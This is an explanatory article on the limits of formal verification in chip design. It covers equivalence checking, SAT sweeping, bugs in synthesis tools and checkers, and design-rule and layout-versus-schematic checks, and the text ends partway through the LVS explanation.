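# Where formal checks stop in semiconductor design

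## The steps of chip design and what a formal check can guarantee

A semiconductor chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries a circuit of transistors, which act as microscopic switches. The largest chips have tens to hundreds of billions of transistors, too many to draw one at a time, so engineers describe the chip in code. Software then turns that code, in stages, into the geometric shapes that a factory prints. An error in a finished chip is expensive. Software can sometimes work around it, but otherwise the company pays for a respin, which is another round of manufacturing with changed masks. Design teams therefore look for errors before manufacturing. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people on chip projects, reports that this work takes roughly half of project time.

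Engineers check a chip design mostly by trying it out on examples, but some checks cover every case. Engineers can prove mathematically that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same function, or that a design has a stated property, and they can run programs that compare every shape in the finished drawing with the factory's rules. A formal check, in this sense, covers every case of a mathematical model of the design. How well its result applies to the physical chip depends on what the model includes and what the engineers compared it with.

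### From requirements to silicon

Chip design starts with written requirements for what the chip should do, how fast it should run, and how much power it should use. For a processor, the next document is the instruction set architecture (ISA), which defines the instructions software can use and what each one does to registers and memory. Architects then choose a microarchitecture, the internal machinery, such as caches and branch predictors, that the processor uses to carry out those instructions. Engineers write the design as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or SystemVerilog. RTL code specifies what each register, a small group of memory cells, holds after each tick of the chip's clock.

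From here on, software does most of the translating. A synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Other tools give every gate a position and every wire a path. The result is the layout, which defines the shapes on each layer of the chip and is usually stored in a format called GDSII. Sending this file to the factory is called tape-out. The factory uses it to make masks, the stencils for printing each layer, and then uses the masks to make the silicon chip.

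At each step, someone has to show that the new description still matches the old one. *SynFuzz* (2025), a study of bugs in synthesis tools, reports that engineers usually treat each level of the design as the "golden" reference for the next.

| Step | Check | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements to architecture | Review by people | Whatever the reviewers notice |
| Architecture to RTL | Simulation; formal property verification | Chosen cases; every case, for the properties someone wrote down |
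| RTL to netlist | Equivalence checking | Every input |
| Netlist to layout | Layout-versus-schematic check (LVS), plus a design-rule check (DRC) against the factory's rules | Every connection and every shape |
| Layout to masks | The factory's own checks of mask data and finished masks | Mask geometry |
| Masks to silicon | Tests on the manufactured chips | Chosen cases |

The top of this chain has no golden reference, because RTL is usually the first complete description of the chip that a machine can process. What comes before it is prose, tables and diagrams. In *Modelling Hardware in Higher Order Logic*, Melham and Norrish use a very small device to show how much such prose can leave open. The device takes in a stream of bits and emits the same stream four cycles later. A second output shows "the last four bits input", unless a control signal switches it to zeros. This description leaves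 open whether "the last four" includes the bit arriving now, and what the device emits in the first cycles, before any input has passed through.

A formula settles both questions. The main output at time *t* equals the input at time *t* − 4, and the second output shows the inputs from *t* − 4 to *t* − 1, so the current bit does not count. The result for the first cycles is a little odd. Time in this logic is a natural number and subtraction stops at zero, so the main output has to repeat the first input bit from *t* = 0 through *t* = 4. The English text does not require this repetition, which results from how the logic subtracts, and a customer might or might not have wanted it.

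Cohn worked on proofs for Viper, a processor that Britain's Ministry of Defence designed for safety-critical uses. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, which Cohn wrote after that work in the 1980s, argues that logic can be applied to a written description of what a chip's architects intend, but nobody can prove that the description is accurate.

### Why simulation can only sample

In simulation, a program imitates the circuit. Engineers feed it input values, cycle after cycle, and compare the outputs with the ones they expect. Harrison (2010), in *Formal Methods at Intel*, calls this "just testing, done on a formal circuit model". Simulation is still the dominant method because it works on almost any design, can run real software, and lets engineers inspect every internal signal.

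Simulation is also slow. In *GSIM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed a widely used simulator as it started the Linux operating system on several processor designs. A small, simple core ran at about 30,000 clock cycles per second. XiangShan, a large open-source processor that can issue six instructions at once, ran at about 900. A finished chip with a 3 GHz clock runs three billion cycles per second, so simulating one second of its operation at 900 cycles per second takes 39 days. Chen and colleagues' new simulator is about seven times faster on this task, which cuts the time to about five days. Teams also load the design into reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), which run much faster but make debugging harder.

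Speed matters because there are too many cases to test. In *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, Pouarz and Agrawal put the processor time needed to try every pair of operands in 16-bit arithmetic at 150 days. That is 2³² pairs, tested at about 330 per second. Ordinary scientific software uses 64-bit double-precision numbers, in which 52 bits store the significand, the digits of the number without its sign and scale. The significands alone allow 2⁵² × 2⁵² = 2¹⁰⁴ pairs, or about 2 × 10³¹, which would take some 2 × 10²¹ years to test at the same rate.

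Simulation tests only a sample of the cases a chip could encounter. Engineers pick cases that look dangerous, add random ones, and measure which parts of the design the tests have exercised. These coverage measurements help engineers find neglected areas, but Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that no single metric can establish completeness. Intel's tests missed the operand pairs that triggered the Pentium processor's division error, which became public in 1994 and for which the company set aside about $475 million.

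### How a formal tool covers every case

A formal check can cover every case without testing each one separately. Harrison's example is an AND gate with seven inputs, which outputs 1 only if every input is 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, but eight cases cover them all. In seven of these, a different input is set to 0 and the other six can have any value, because a single 0 forces the output to 0. In the eighth, every input is 1.

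A formal tool translates the circuit into a formula of Boolean logic, whose variables are either true or false, and adds a condition that describes a fault, such as two versions of the circuit producing different outputs from the same inputs. It then runs a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for values of the variables that make the whole formula true. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample, a concrete input that an engineer can replay in simulation. If it establishes that there are none, the tool has proved that no input can cause the fault. The solver does not have to try each input separately, because when a partial choice of values leads to a contradiction, it identifies the few choices that caused it and rules out every combination that contains them, often an enormous number at once.

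Circuits with registers can run for any number of clock cycles, so checking them usually requires an inductive invariant. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, define it by three conditions: it holds in every initial state, every clock step preserves it, and it implies the property the engineers want. A SAT solver can again check each condition, and if all three hold, the property holds for runs of any length.

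The gain over simulation can be very large. Pouarz and Agrawal, working at the tool maker Mentor and at Arm, took less than an hour to prove that a single-precision adder matched Arm's reference model. The double-precision adder took about five hours, after they had split the inputs into nine groups. The tool could not finish the proof for the double-precision multiplier in one piece, so the engineers had to break the core of the problem by hand into 99 smaller jobs. A formal run can thus end in a proof, a counterexample, or no answer because it runs out of time or memory.

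### The form of a formal guarantee

When a formal check does succeed, its result always has the same form:

> A model M, under assumptions A, agrees with a reference R.

M is the tool's mathematical description of the design. A is a set of conditions, mostly on the inputs, that the proof assumes. R is what the engineers check the design against: a specification, a single property, or an earlier description of the same circuit. "Agrees" can mean either equivalence or implication. Equivalence means that M and R allow exactly the same behaviour. Implication is weaker, and means that R allows everything M can do but may allow other behaviour too.

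A theorem from Melham and Norrish's slides illustrates M, R and A. M is a flip-flop, a one-bit memory cell that copies its input whenever the clock signal rises and otherwise keeps its value. R is a plain delay, whose output is the input from one clock cycle earlier. The theorem states that the flip-flop behaves as this delay under assumption A, which is that the clock never stops for good. This assumption is easy to overlook. Designers do stop clocks to save power, and if a clock stays stopped, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the circuit. M is also idealised, because it copies its input perfectly at every rising edge, whereas a real flip-flop can fail to do so if the input changes too close to the edge.

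The two layout checks, DRC and LVS, fit the same form, and engineers often list them with the proofs. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026), for instance, lists DRC, LVS, timing analysis and equivalence checking together as the checks that a design must pass before tape-out. But DRC and LVS are exhaustive rule checks on a single finite layout, while equivalence checking and property verification are mathematical proofs about all possible behaviour. DRC measures widths and distances and compares them with the factory's rulebook. LVS reads the transistors and connections out of the shapes and compares them with the netlist. Neither checks what the circuit does with any input, so a circuit that was meant to add but subtracts will pass both, as long as the netlist also subtracts and the layout follows the factory's rules.

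### Where the guarantee stops

*Floating-Point Verification* (Harrison, 2007) describes a chain from the actual requirements to a mathematical specification, then to a mathematical model, and finally to the actual system. A proof can connect only the specification and the model. The guarantee can fail in four ways: the specification may be wrong or incomplete, the proof's assumptions may be false, the model may omit something physical, or the program that carries out the proof may make an error.

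Simulation has the same two limits as a formal check, because it also relies on a model of the chip and on somebody's idea of the right answer. Harrison (1999), in *Formal Verification of Floating-Point Arithmetic*, remarked that the same criticisms apply to certain kinds of testing. Tests on finished silicon don't rely on a model, but they cover only the cases they try. They also cost more, and engineers can see little of what happens inside the chip.

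Cohn's project found minor errors in Viper's R, the processor's top-level specification. The manufactured chips did not have these errors, apparently because the factory had worked from other documents. The gaps in the specification were more serious. It described how Viper fetches, decodes and executes instructions, but not what happens when an operator resets the machine or when the memory fails to respond in time, so no proof against it could show that Viper resets correctly. The Spectre attacks, which researchers published from 2018 on, exploit a similar gap, since an ISA normally specifies the results of instructions but not how long they take.

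A proof is often impossible without assumptions. Cohn had to assume that nobody reset Viper in the middle of an instruction. Reid explains in *Limitations of ISA-Formal* that Arm's processor proofs replace the memory system, which is too large for the tools, with a black box that may do anything the memory interface allows. That is sensible, provided that someone checks by other means that the real memory system keeps to the interface. The assumptions appear as conditions in the theorem, but summaries tend to omit them. Promotional material for Viper advertised a proof that the chip conformed to its specification, but Cohn knew of no formal proof at or near the level of the gates.

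M can leave out almost any part of physics. The most detailed model of Viper in the project contained no transistors, electrical effects or timing problems, and Cohn thought unsuspected errors were especially likely in those areas. Harrison gives the example of Intel, which found in 1978 that some of its memory chips were losing bits. The cause was alpha particles from the ceramic packaging, which was made in a factory on a river downstream from the waste of an old uranium mine. Such failures are rare, and Harrison thinks ordinary engineering practice controls them well. Paulson (2025) gives roughly the same answer to philosophical critics of verification in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, arguing that models leave out overheating, melted components and covert channels, and that engineers must deal with each omission somehow, though not necessarily by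 proof. A model can also be an inaccurate copy of the design. When translating a diagram of Viper into logic, Cohn at first swapped two line names, derived plausible results from the flawed version, and found the mistake only later, in an unsystematic inspection.

The checker is itself a large program and can have bugs. *Automatic Test Case Generation for Jasper App HDL Compiler* (2025) describes how engineers look for them in one commercial formal tool by feeding randomly generated test cases to the part that reads the design code. Another remedy is for the tool to produce a certificate, which is evidence that a simpler, independent program can check. Cohn described this idea earlier and credited it to K. Hanna. It has since become practical. The Hardware Model Checking Competition, a contest for formal tools, made certificates compulsory in 2024, and *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware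 Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that checking all of the winner's certificates added 34 percent to its running time. Certificates are less established in equivalence checking. Seufert and Scholl, who built an equivalence checker that issues them, knew of no other dedicated tool that does. The competition's certificates apply to the circuit file that the solver received, so checking them would not reveal a mistake in translating the RTL into that file.

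## Equivalence checking and the errors it preserves

Equivalence checking usually compares the RTL with the netlist that a synthesis tool made from it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Your FPGA Synthesis Flow Requires Verification* says the availability of such checkers was a key factor in making synthesis a standard part of chip design. The checkers catch human mistakes as well as software faults. Greaves's *Boolean Equivalence Checker* lists hand-built circuits and manual edits to a synthesis tool's output as possible sources of error, along with faults in the tools.

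### Comparing circuits one clock tick at a time

A combinational circuit has no memory, so its outputs depend only on its present inputs. Two such circuits are combinationally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every combination of input values.

Real chips have registers, which the tool must first remove from the problem. It pairs each register in the RTL with one in the netlist and cuts both circuits at these points. The value a register holds becomes an extra input shared by both circuits, and the value it will hold after the next clock tick becomes an extra output. Only combinational logic remains between the cuts. As Kuehlmann explains in work on equivalence checking, the comparison of a large design then becomes many separate checks, one for each output and each register's next value.

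If all these checks succeed, the two circuits agree for runs of any length. Paired registers start with equal values, and a clock tick that begins with equal registers and inputs also ends with equal registers. However, the cuts can cause false alarms because the solver may assign the registers any values, including combinations that never occur in the working chip.

The tool adds an XOR gate for each pair of outputs, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. An OR gate combines the XOR results into a single output. Engineers call this construction a miter, and later papers usually trace it to Brand's *Verification of large synthesized designs* (1993). The miter outputs 1 if any pair of outputs differs, so the tool uses a SAT solver to search for an input that makes it 1.

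The carry of an adder makes a small example. A one-bit adder adds two bits, *a* and *b*, and an incoming carry, *c*. It has to carry a 1 to the next position whenever at least two of the three are 1. With AND written as a product, OR as + and XOR as ⊕, two possible formulas for the outgoing carry are:

> F = ab + c(a ⊕ b)
>
> G = ab + ac + bc

If *a* and *b* are both 1, F and G output 1. If *a* and *b* are both 0, F and G output 0. If *a* and *b* differ, F and G output *c*. These cases cover all eight input combinations, so F and G are equivalent and their miter never outputs 1.

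Suppose someone types AND instead of XOR in F. The formula becomes ab + c(ab), which is just ab, so the output no longer depends on the incoming carry, *c*. The solver can return the counterexample *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1. The correct carry is 1, because 1 + 0 + 1 is 2, or 10 in binary, but the faulty formula gives 0.

Typing OR instead of XOR would have been harmless, because the two differ only when *a* and *b* are both 1, and in that case the term ab already makes the carry 1. Synthesis tools search for substitutions like this because one gate may be smaller or faster than another. The check works the same way no matter who or what proposes the change, including an AI system.

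### Decision diagrams and SAT sweeping

An older method than SAT solving uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are flowcharts for evaluating Boolean functions. A BDD tests the variables in a fixed order, omits tests that don't affect the result, and stores identical parts only once. For a given order, each function has exactly one such diagram, so two circuits are equivalent exactly when their diagrams are identical. The diagram for the carry tests *a* and then *b*, and tests *c* only if *a* and *b* differ. F and G both have this diagram.

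The weakness of BDDs is their size, which can vary dramatically with variable order, as Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* that BDDs were common before 2000 but run out of memory on large arithmetic circuits.

Most current tools use SAT sweeping instead. Synthesis usually changes a circuit piece by piece, so many wires in the netlist still carry the same function as some wire in the RTL. F and G, for example, both contain the product ab. The tool first simulates both circuits with random inputs and groups the wires whose values always matched. These wires are only candidates for equivalence, because they may differ on an input that the simulation did not try.

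The tool then tests the candidates, working from the inputs towards the outputs. In the test described in *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018), the solver checks whether wire *p* can be 1 while wire *q* is 0, and whether *p* can be 0 while *q* is 1. If neither is possible, the tool merges the two wires. Each merger makes the miter smaller and the later proofs easier. By the time the tool reaches the outputs, the two circuits may have so much in common that little remains to prove.

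### Why multipliers and dividers are hard

Sweeping works badly when the two circuits have few internal points in common, or when a single pair of wires is too hard for the solver. Multipliers can have both problems. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other and then adds up the results. Two designs may add these results in different orders, and then their intermediate sums don't match.

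The additions also produce long chains of XOR gates. An XOR gate's output can't be determined until all its inputs are known, whereas a single 0 input is enough to determine an AND gate's output. A solver that has fixed only some of the values therefore rarely finds the contradictions that let it rule out many cases at once. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove within 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers were equal.

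A method called exact simulation did it in four minutes. It assigns carefully chosen numbers to the inputs and calculates a number for each wire, so that two wires get the same number only if they have the same function. The method needs a lot of memory, because each number has 2ᴺ bits for a circuit with *N* inputs. That is half a gigabyte per wire for 32 inputs and an impractical amount for 64.

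Chen and colleagues wrote a program that chooses between SAT solving and exact simulation for each pair of wires. One industrial circuit had 48 pairs to prove. The SAT solver could not solve ten of them within an hour, but exact simulation solved each of these in less than two and a half minutes. Exact simulation failed on 16 other pairs, while the solver needed less than a hundredth of a second. Out of 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, the combined program proved 23 more than the equivalence checker in ABC, a widely used open-source tool.

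Algebra offers another way around the XOR chains. *RTLREX* (2026), a system that reconstructs readable RTL from netlists, uses it for circuits with many multiplications. The simplest building block is a half adder, which adds two bits *a* and *b* and outputs a sum bit *s* and a carry *c*. In ordinary arithmetic, where + now means addition, *s* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab* and *c* = *ab*. Hence:

> s + 2c = (a + b − 2ab) + 2ab = a + b

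The product term cancels, and the tool can replace the two gates with a plain sum. After enough such replacements, it can subtract one circuit's formula from the other's. If the difference is zero, the circuits are equivalent.

Dividers add a further difficulty. The hardware finds the quotient in steps, and each step depends on the remainder left by all the earlier ones. The natural statement of correctness is that the quotient times the divisor plus the remainder equals the original number, and that the remainder is smaller than the divisor, so a proof has to deal with multiplication as well as division.

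*A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) says that SAT sweeping and computer algebra have settled combinational equivalence checking as an engineering task. That seems fair for most synthesised logic, but less so for arithmetic. *RTLREX* still has an "unknown" verdict for comparisons it cannot complete, and *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) tries to reshape miters, particularly their XOR logic, so that solvers can handle them.

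### When registers move

Pairing registers works only if the netlist keeps the registers of the RTL. The slowest path between two registers limits a chip's clock speed, so a synthesis tool may move a register to a better place along the path, which is called retiming. In an example from Seufert and Scholl, two registers *a* and *b* feed an AND gate, and the tool replaces them with one register *c* after the gate. Register *c* has no matching register in the RTL, although it always equals *a* AND *b*.

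Such changes require sequential equivalence checking. Two circuits are sequentially equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every sequence of inputs after reset, even if their registers differ. The proof usually needs an inductive invariant that relates the two sets of registers, and finding one can be difficult even for a tiny circuit.

Another of Seufert and Scholl's examples shows why. The original circuit computes the AND of three inputs and passes the result through two registers in series. The retimed version stores the three inputs first, combines two of them, stores again, and then completes the AND. The obvious invariant, that the two outputs are equal, isn't inductive. The solver can start from a state in which the outputs agree, the original's first register holds 0, and the retimed version's first three registers all hold 1. One clock tick later, the outputs differ. The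 real circuits never reach this state, but the tool has to prove that. The proof succeeds once the tool adds a second condition, that the original's first register always equals the AND of the retimed version's first three.

Checking sequential equivalence is PSPACE-complete in general, and researchers believe this makes it harder than checking combinational equivalence, which is coNP-complete. Checking a known retiming invariant is only as hard as checking combinational equivalence. Verification becomes more difficult when synthesis also restructures the logic, because this obscures where the registers moved. Seufert and Scholl's program verified a retimed bus controller in less than three minutes, but after the synthesis tool had also restructured the logic between the registers, none of the four programs they tried finished within the time and memory limits.

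### Comparing hardware with a C program

For arithmetic, engineers often have a reference program in C, C++ or SystemC (a C++ library for describing hardware) that is simpler than the RTL and calculates the right result without modeling clock cycles. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell C-to-RTL checkers that compare the two. If the hardware takes several cycles, the tool can make one copy of the circuit per cycle, connect the copies, and compare the results at the end of the operation.

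The two sides of an equivalence check can work in different ways. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved that a hardware sorter for eight numbers matches a C++ program, although the program uses bubble sort, which swaps neighbours one pair at a time, and the hardware uses a parallel method. The paper also compared a netlist with a reference written in PyTorch, a machine learning library. Both multiplied two short lists of 8-bit numbers element by element and added up the products. They were equivalent with 8-bit outputs, but with 32-bit outputs the solver found a difference caused by how the hardware extended the sign of intermediate values. Sign extension affects only the upper bits of a number, so the 8-bit proof was correct but did not cover the bits that were wrong.

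A C program can itself be too complicated to trust as the final reference. *Equivalence Checking of a Floating-Point Unit Against a High-Level C Model* therefore checks a commercial Arm unit in two steps. One tool compares a C model of the unit with a more abstract C reference, and another compares the RTL with the C model.

### What an equivalence proof lets through

Suppose the engineer had typed AND instead of XOR in the adder's RTL. Synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist that also computes ab, so the miter never outputs 1 and the tool correctly reports that the two are equivalent. A netlist that reproduced the faulty table behind the Pentium's division error would also have passed. A separate C reference would expose the adder's error, unless its author had made the same mistake.

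Errors can also enter through the cell library, the catalogue that defines what each type of gate does. If the synthesis tool and the checker read the same wrong entry, the proof will succeed. *SynFuzz* looks for both library and synthesis errors by testing the netlist directly.

Another gap comes from X, a value that a Verilog signal can have besides 0 and 1. X means "unknown" in simulation, but in synthesis, as *I'm Still in Love with My X* explains, designers use it to mean that either 0 or 1 will do. The University of Cambridge's *Don't care states in HDL* gives the example of a unit that adds, inverts or subtracts, depending on which of three control signals is on, and outputs X if none of them is. In that case, the synthesis tool may choose whatever output makes the circuit smallest.

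The checker has to allow for this choice, so it can't require the netlist and the RTL to behave identically in every case. YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation*, the documentation of an open-source checker, gives a one-way condition that every output sequence of the netlist must be compatible with one that the RTL permits. If a bug elsewhere switches all three control signals off, the unit produces an arbitrary result, and the proof remains valid.

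Simulation may not reveal the problem either. When a Verilog simulator reaches an "if" whose condition is X, it takes the "else" branch, but the real hardware might take the other one. Turpin (2003), writing at Arm, warned in *The Dangers of Living with an X* that RTL simulation can therefore pass where netlist simulation fails. Equivalence checkers often miss these bugs because users configure them to ignore X. Many differences that involve X are harmless, though. A contributor to DeepChip's engineers' mailing list (*ESNUG 495 Item 6*, 2011) gives the example of RTL that computes *a* AND NOT *a*. If *a* is X, the simulator outputs X, but the netlist outputs a constant 0, which is correct whether *a* is 0 or 1.

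An equivalence checker usually treats memories and analog circuits, such as the clock generator, as black boxes. It proves that both versions of the design send the same signals into the box and assumes that the same signals come out, without checking what happens inside. It cannot check the inside of an analog circuit, because continuously varying voltages have no Boolean function to compare.

Engineers also give the checker constraints. A netlist often contains test circuitry that the RTL lacks, so they fix the signal that activates it at 0, and the proof then doesn't cover test mode. Pairing the wrong registers tends to cause a false alarm rather than hide an error. If the paired registers start with equal values and every comparison succeeds, the circuits are equivalent whatever the registers are called. The greater risks are wrong starting values and registers that the user excludes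 from the comparison. O'Reilly's *Formal verification's greatest bloopers*, a textbook chapter, describes real designs that contained errors although engineers had "formally proven" them. Misunderstood assumptions were one cause, and the chapter recommends reviewing the reset conditions and testing the assumptions in simulation.

### Bugs in synthesis tools

Much of this checking is necessary because synthesis tools make mistakes. Herklotz and Wickerson (2020) tested how often they do in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*. Their program, Verismith, generated random but valid Verilog, gave it to a synthesis tool and ran an equivalence check on the resulting netlist. The random designs avoided undefined values, so any mismatch meant a fault in a tool. When Verismith found a mismatch, it cut the design down to a few lines that still triggered the fault. The tests used 18,000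 hours of processor time.

| Synthesis tool | Random designs | Designs with a wrong netlist |
|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 27.1% |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 2.3% |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 2.4% |
| XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 1.1% |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0% |
| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1 | 43 | 39.5% |

One bug can cause thousands of random designs to fail, so the percentages make bugs look more numerous than they are. All 17 failures in Quartus Prime Lite involved the same Verilog function. Herklotz and Wickerson reported 11 distinct cases to the developers: seven wrong netlists, three crashes, and one error in a simulator they used to confirm the results. They ran the same designs through four versions of Vivado and found that updates fixed some failures and introduced others.

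One of the Yosys bugs shows how small such an error can be. The design multiplies a three-bit number *w* by 6, keeps the lowest three bits of the product, and shifts a 1 to the right by that many places. For *w* = 4, the product is 24, or 011000 in binary. Its lowest three bits are 000, so the 1 should stay in place and the output should be 1. When Yosys simplified the multiplication and the shift together, it did not cut the product to three bits. The netlist therefore shifted the 1 by 24 places and output 0.

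The method works only on designs that the checker can handle. Herklotz and Wickerson left division out of most tests because the circuits became too large. When they combined all of a design's outputs into one bit with XOR, the share of checks that did not finish rose from about 5 percent to about 29 percent.

Later campaigns kept finding bugs. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) reports three crashes and 11 cases of incorrect synthesis in development versions of FPGA tools. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) found 18 bugs in three months. One involves zero-width signals, which a simulator may treat as 0 and Yosys as unknown. Most of the bugs in *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) are crashes, which waste time but do not silently produce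 a wrong circuit. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) also found 16 bugs in three simulators, 15 of them new.

Errors can also arise after synthesis, when place-and-route software decides where the gates and wires go. This software often changes the logic again to save space or time, after most checks are over. In *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026) fed 57,316 random netlists to Vivado, which holds certificates under two industrial safety standards. Vivado changed the function of about 3.3 percent of them. They traced these failures to two bugs, one of which AMD, the maker of Vivado, has fixed. The fixed bug made Vivado replace a constant 1 at the input of a small lookup table with a 0.

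The failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary designs, because Cosgrove and colleagues deliberately gave the random netlists structures that synthesis tools do not normally produce. The solver also proved only 3,475 of the results equivalent. For nearly 50,000 others, the researchers had to rely on simulation with 100,000 random inputs.

All these synthesis and place-and-route studies tested FPGA tools. Teams that design custom chips routinely run equivalence checks, but Semiconductor Engineering notes that FPGA teams do so much less often, partly because they can still fix a bug found in the lab. FPGA teams therefore use the tools with the best-documented bugs but are the least likely to catch those bugs with a proof.

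### Bugs in the equivalence checkers

In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues looked for bugs in three commercial C-to-RTL checkers. They generated small SystemC programs without inputs, ran each one to get its result, and used the checker to compare the program with a circuit that simply outputs this number. They therefore knew that the right verdict was always "equivalent", whereas with random pairs of programs they would have needed another checker to determine it.

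When a checker wrongly reported a difference, it also gave the value it had computed for the program. Pardalos and colleagues then built a circuit that outputs this wrong value and ran the check again, which could turn the false alarm into a much more serious error, a false proof. They found 16 bugs, 12 of which the vendors had confirmed by publication. Seven of the confirmed bugs led a checker to wrongly declare equivalence.

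In one example, −1 is stored as the ten-bit number 11111111.00, with eight bits before the binary point and two after it. Converting it to an eight-bit whole number should drop the two bits after the point and leave 11111111. The checker instead dropped the first two bits and accepted a circuit that outputs 11111100.

In *Testing and verifying the tools of hardware design*, Wickerson (2025) called synthesis tools and equivalence checkers "too buggy" and argued that more rigorous engineering could make them more suitable for safety-critical uses.

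A wrong netlist passes only if the checker has a bug that hides the error, which is unlikely when different people wrote the synthesis tool and the checker. It is more likely when the two programs share code. Herklotz and Wickerson's checker used Yosys to read the Verilog, so if Yosys parsed a design incorrectly, the checker used the same incorrect version and reported no difference. To avoid this, they compared the netlist from Yosys with one that another company's tool had made from the same design.

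## Layout checks and what a clean layout says about silicon

Place-and-route software turns the netlist into a file of polygons, each assigned to a layer. Some layers outline diffusion, the regions of silicon that will conduct. Another holds strips of polysilicon, which form the transistors' gates, and the layers above hold metal wires and the contacts that join one layer to the next. Equivalence checking stops at the netlist, so the design-rule check (DRC) and the layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) have to cover these shapes. Engineers call a layout "clean" when neither check has an unresolved error.

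### What a design rule measures

Most design rules set a minimum width, spacing or enclosure. *Design rules*, an online reference table, gives these values for the lowest metal layer of a generic 0.13-micrometre process:

| Rule | Minimum | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a wire | 0.18 µm | A break in the wire |
| Space between two wires | 0.18 µm | A bridge between the wires |
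| Metal beyond a contact, at the sides | 0.01 µm | A contact that partly misses the wire |
| Metal beyond a contact, at the ends | 0.06 µm | The same, where printing shortens the wire |

The enclosure rules exist because the factory prints metal and contacts with different masks, which never line up perfectly.

A rule can also depend on a shape's surroundings. In the same table, a wire at least 0.26 µm but less than 1.54 µm wide must stay at least 0.22 µm from its neighbour if the two run side by side for 0.66 µm or more. Two wires of minimum width may therefore run 0.20 µm apart for 1 µm. If a designer widens one of them to 0.30 µm and keeps the same gap, the layout breaks the rule, but it would pass if the wires ran side by side for only 0.5 µm.

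The factory supplies its rules as a rule deck, a program in the checking tool's own language. For the spacing rule, the program merges all touching shapes on the metal layer and then searches for facing edges less than 0.18 µm apart. It writes each violation's coordinates and rule number to a results file. Engineers overlay these results on the layout, correct the shapes and run the deck again.

The limits come from experience with a particular process, and they vary a good deal between processes. Wells, the regions of silicon that hold one type of transistor, are an example. Tiwari's *TinyFlow Design Rules Manual (v0.3)* (2026), a teaching manual at Cornell, expresses every rule as a multiple of a unit called λ. A well must be at least 12λ wide and 6λ from the next well at the same voltage, so the minimum gap is half the minimum width. sky130-unofficial's *Summary of Key Periphery Rules*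 lists a minimum width of 0.84 µm and a minimum gap of 1.27 µm for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, so there the minimum gap is larger than the minimum width.

A layout that only just meets the minimum dimensions can still have manufacturing problems. For example, a polysilicon gate has to extend past the edge of the diffusion, or current could slip around its end. *Design rules* sets the minimum overhang at 0.18 µm but recommends 0.20 µm. A layout that uses 0.18 µm everywhere is just as clean as one that uses 0.20 µm, although the manufacturer evidently prefers the second.

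Small differences in risk matter because a chip repeats the same structure so often. If a chip has *n* contacts and each fails independently with probability *p*, the share of chips without a failed contact is:

> (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

DRC checks whether each shape in a layout is legal. It doesn't estimate how many chips will work, so two layouts with very different yields can both pass. For example, if a chip has a billion contacts and each has a one in ten billion chance of failing, about 90 percent of chips will have no failed contact. If the chance is one in a billion, only about 37 percent will. Factories partly make up for this with lists of patterns that are legal but print badly, and with simulations of the printing process.

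### Waivers and exemptions

A DRC run on a real chip often ends with errors that nobody plans to fix. Memory cells are a common case. A factory may let its own memory cells break the general spacing rules to save area, because it has tested those exact shapes in silicon.

For other violations, the design team can ask the factory for a waiver. The team specifies the rule, the location or cell, and the reason, and the factory's engineers decide whether to accept the risk. The tool then hides or marks the matching errors in later runs, so a clean result assumes that the waiver is valid. If someone edits the cell after the approval, a waiver that applies to the whole cell may hide an error that the factory never considered.

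The rules can also contain exemptions. SkyWater PDK's *Periphery Rules*, for instance, exempts cells whose names end in "_buildspace" from a spacing rule for the chip's frame. This exemption depends on a cell's name rather than its shape, so a cell given that ending by mistake would also be exempt.

### How LVS recovers a circuit from shapes

*LVS Introduction*, in the manual for the open-source layout tool KLayout, uses an inverter as its example. An inverter outputs the opposite of its input and needs only two transistors. A PMOS transistor connects the output to the supply, VDD, when the input is 0, and an NMOS transistor connects it to ground, VSS, when the input is 1.

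The tool first looks for places where polysilicon crosses diffusion. Each overlap is the gate of a transistor, and the diffusion on either side forms its source and drain, the two ends of the switch. According to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, this step uses only the geometry of the layers. The tool also measures each transistor. In KLayout's *LVS Input/Output*, this inverter's PMOS transistor has a gate 0.25 µm long and 1.5 µm wide. Its source has an area of 0.675 µm² and a perimeter of 3.9 µm, which fits a rectangle of 1.5 by 0.45 µm.

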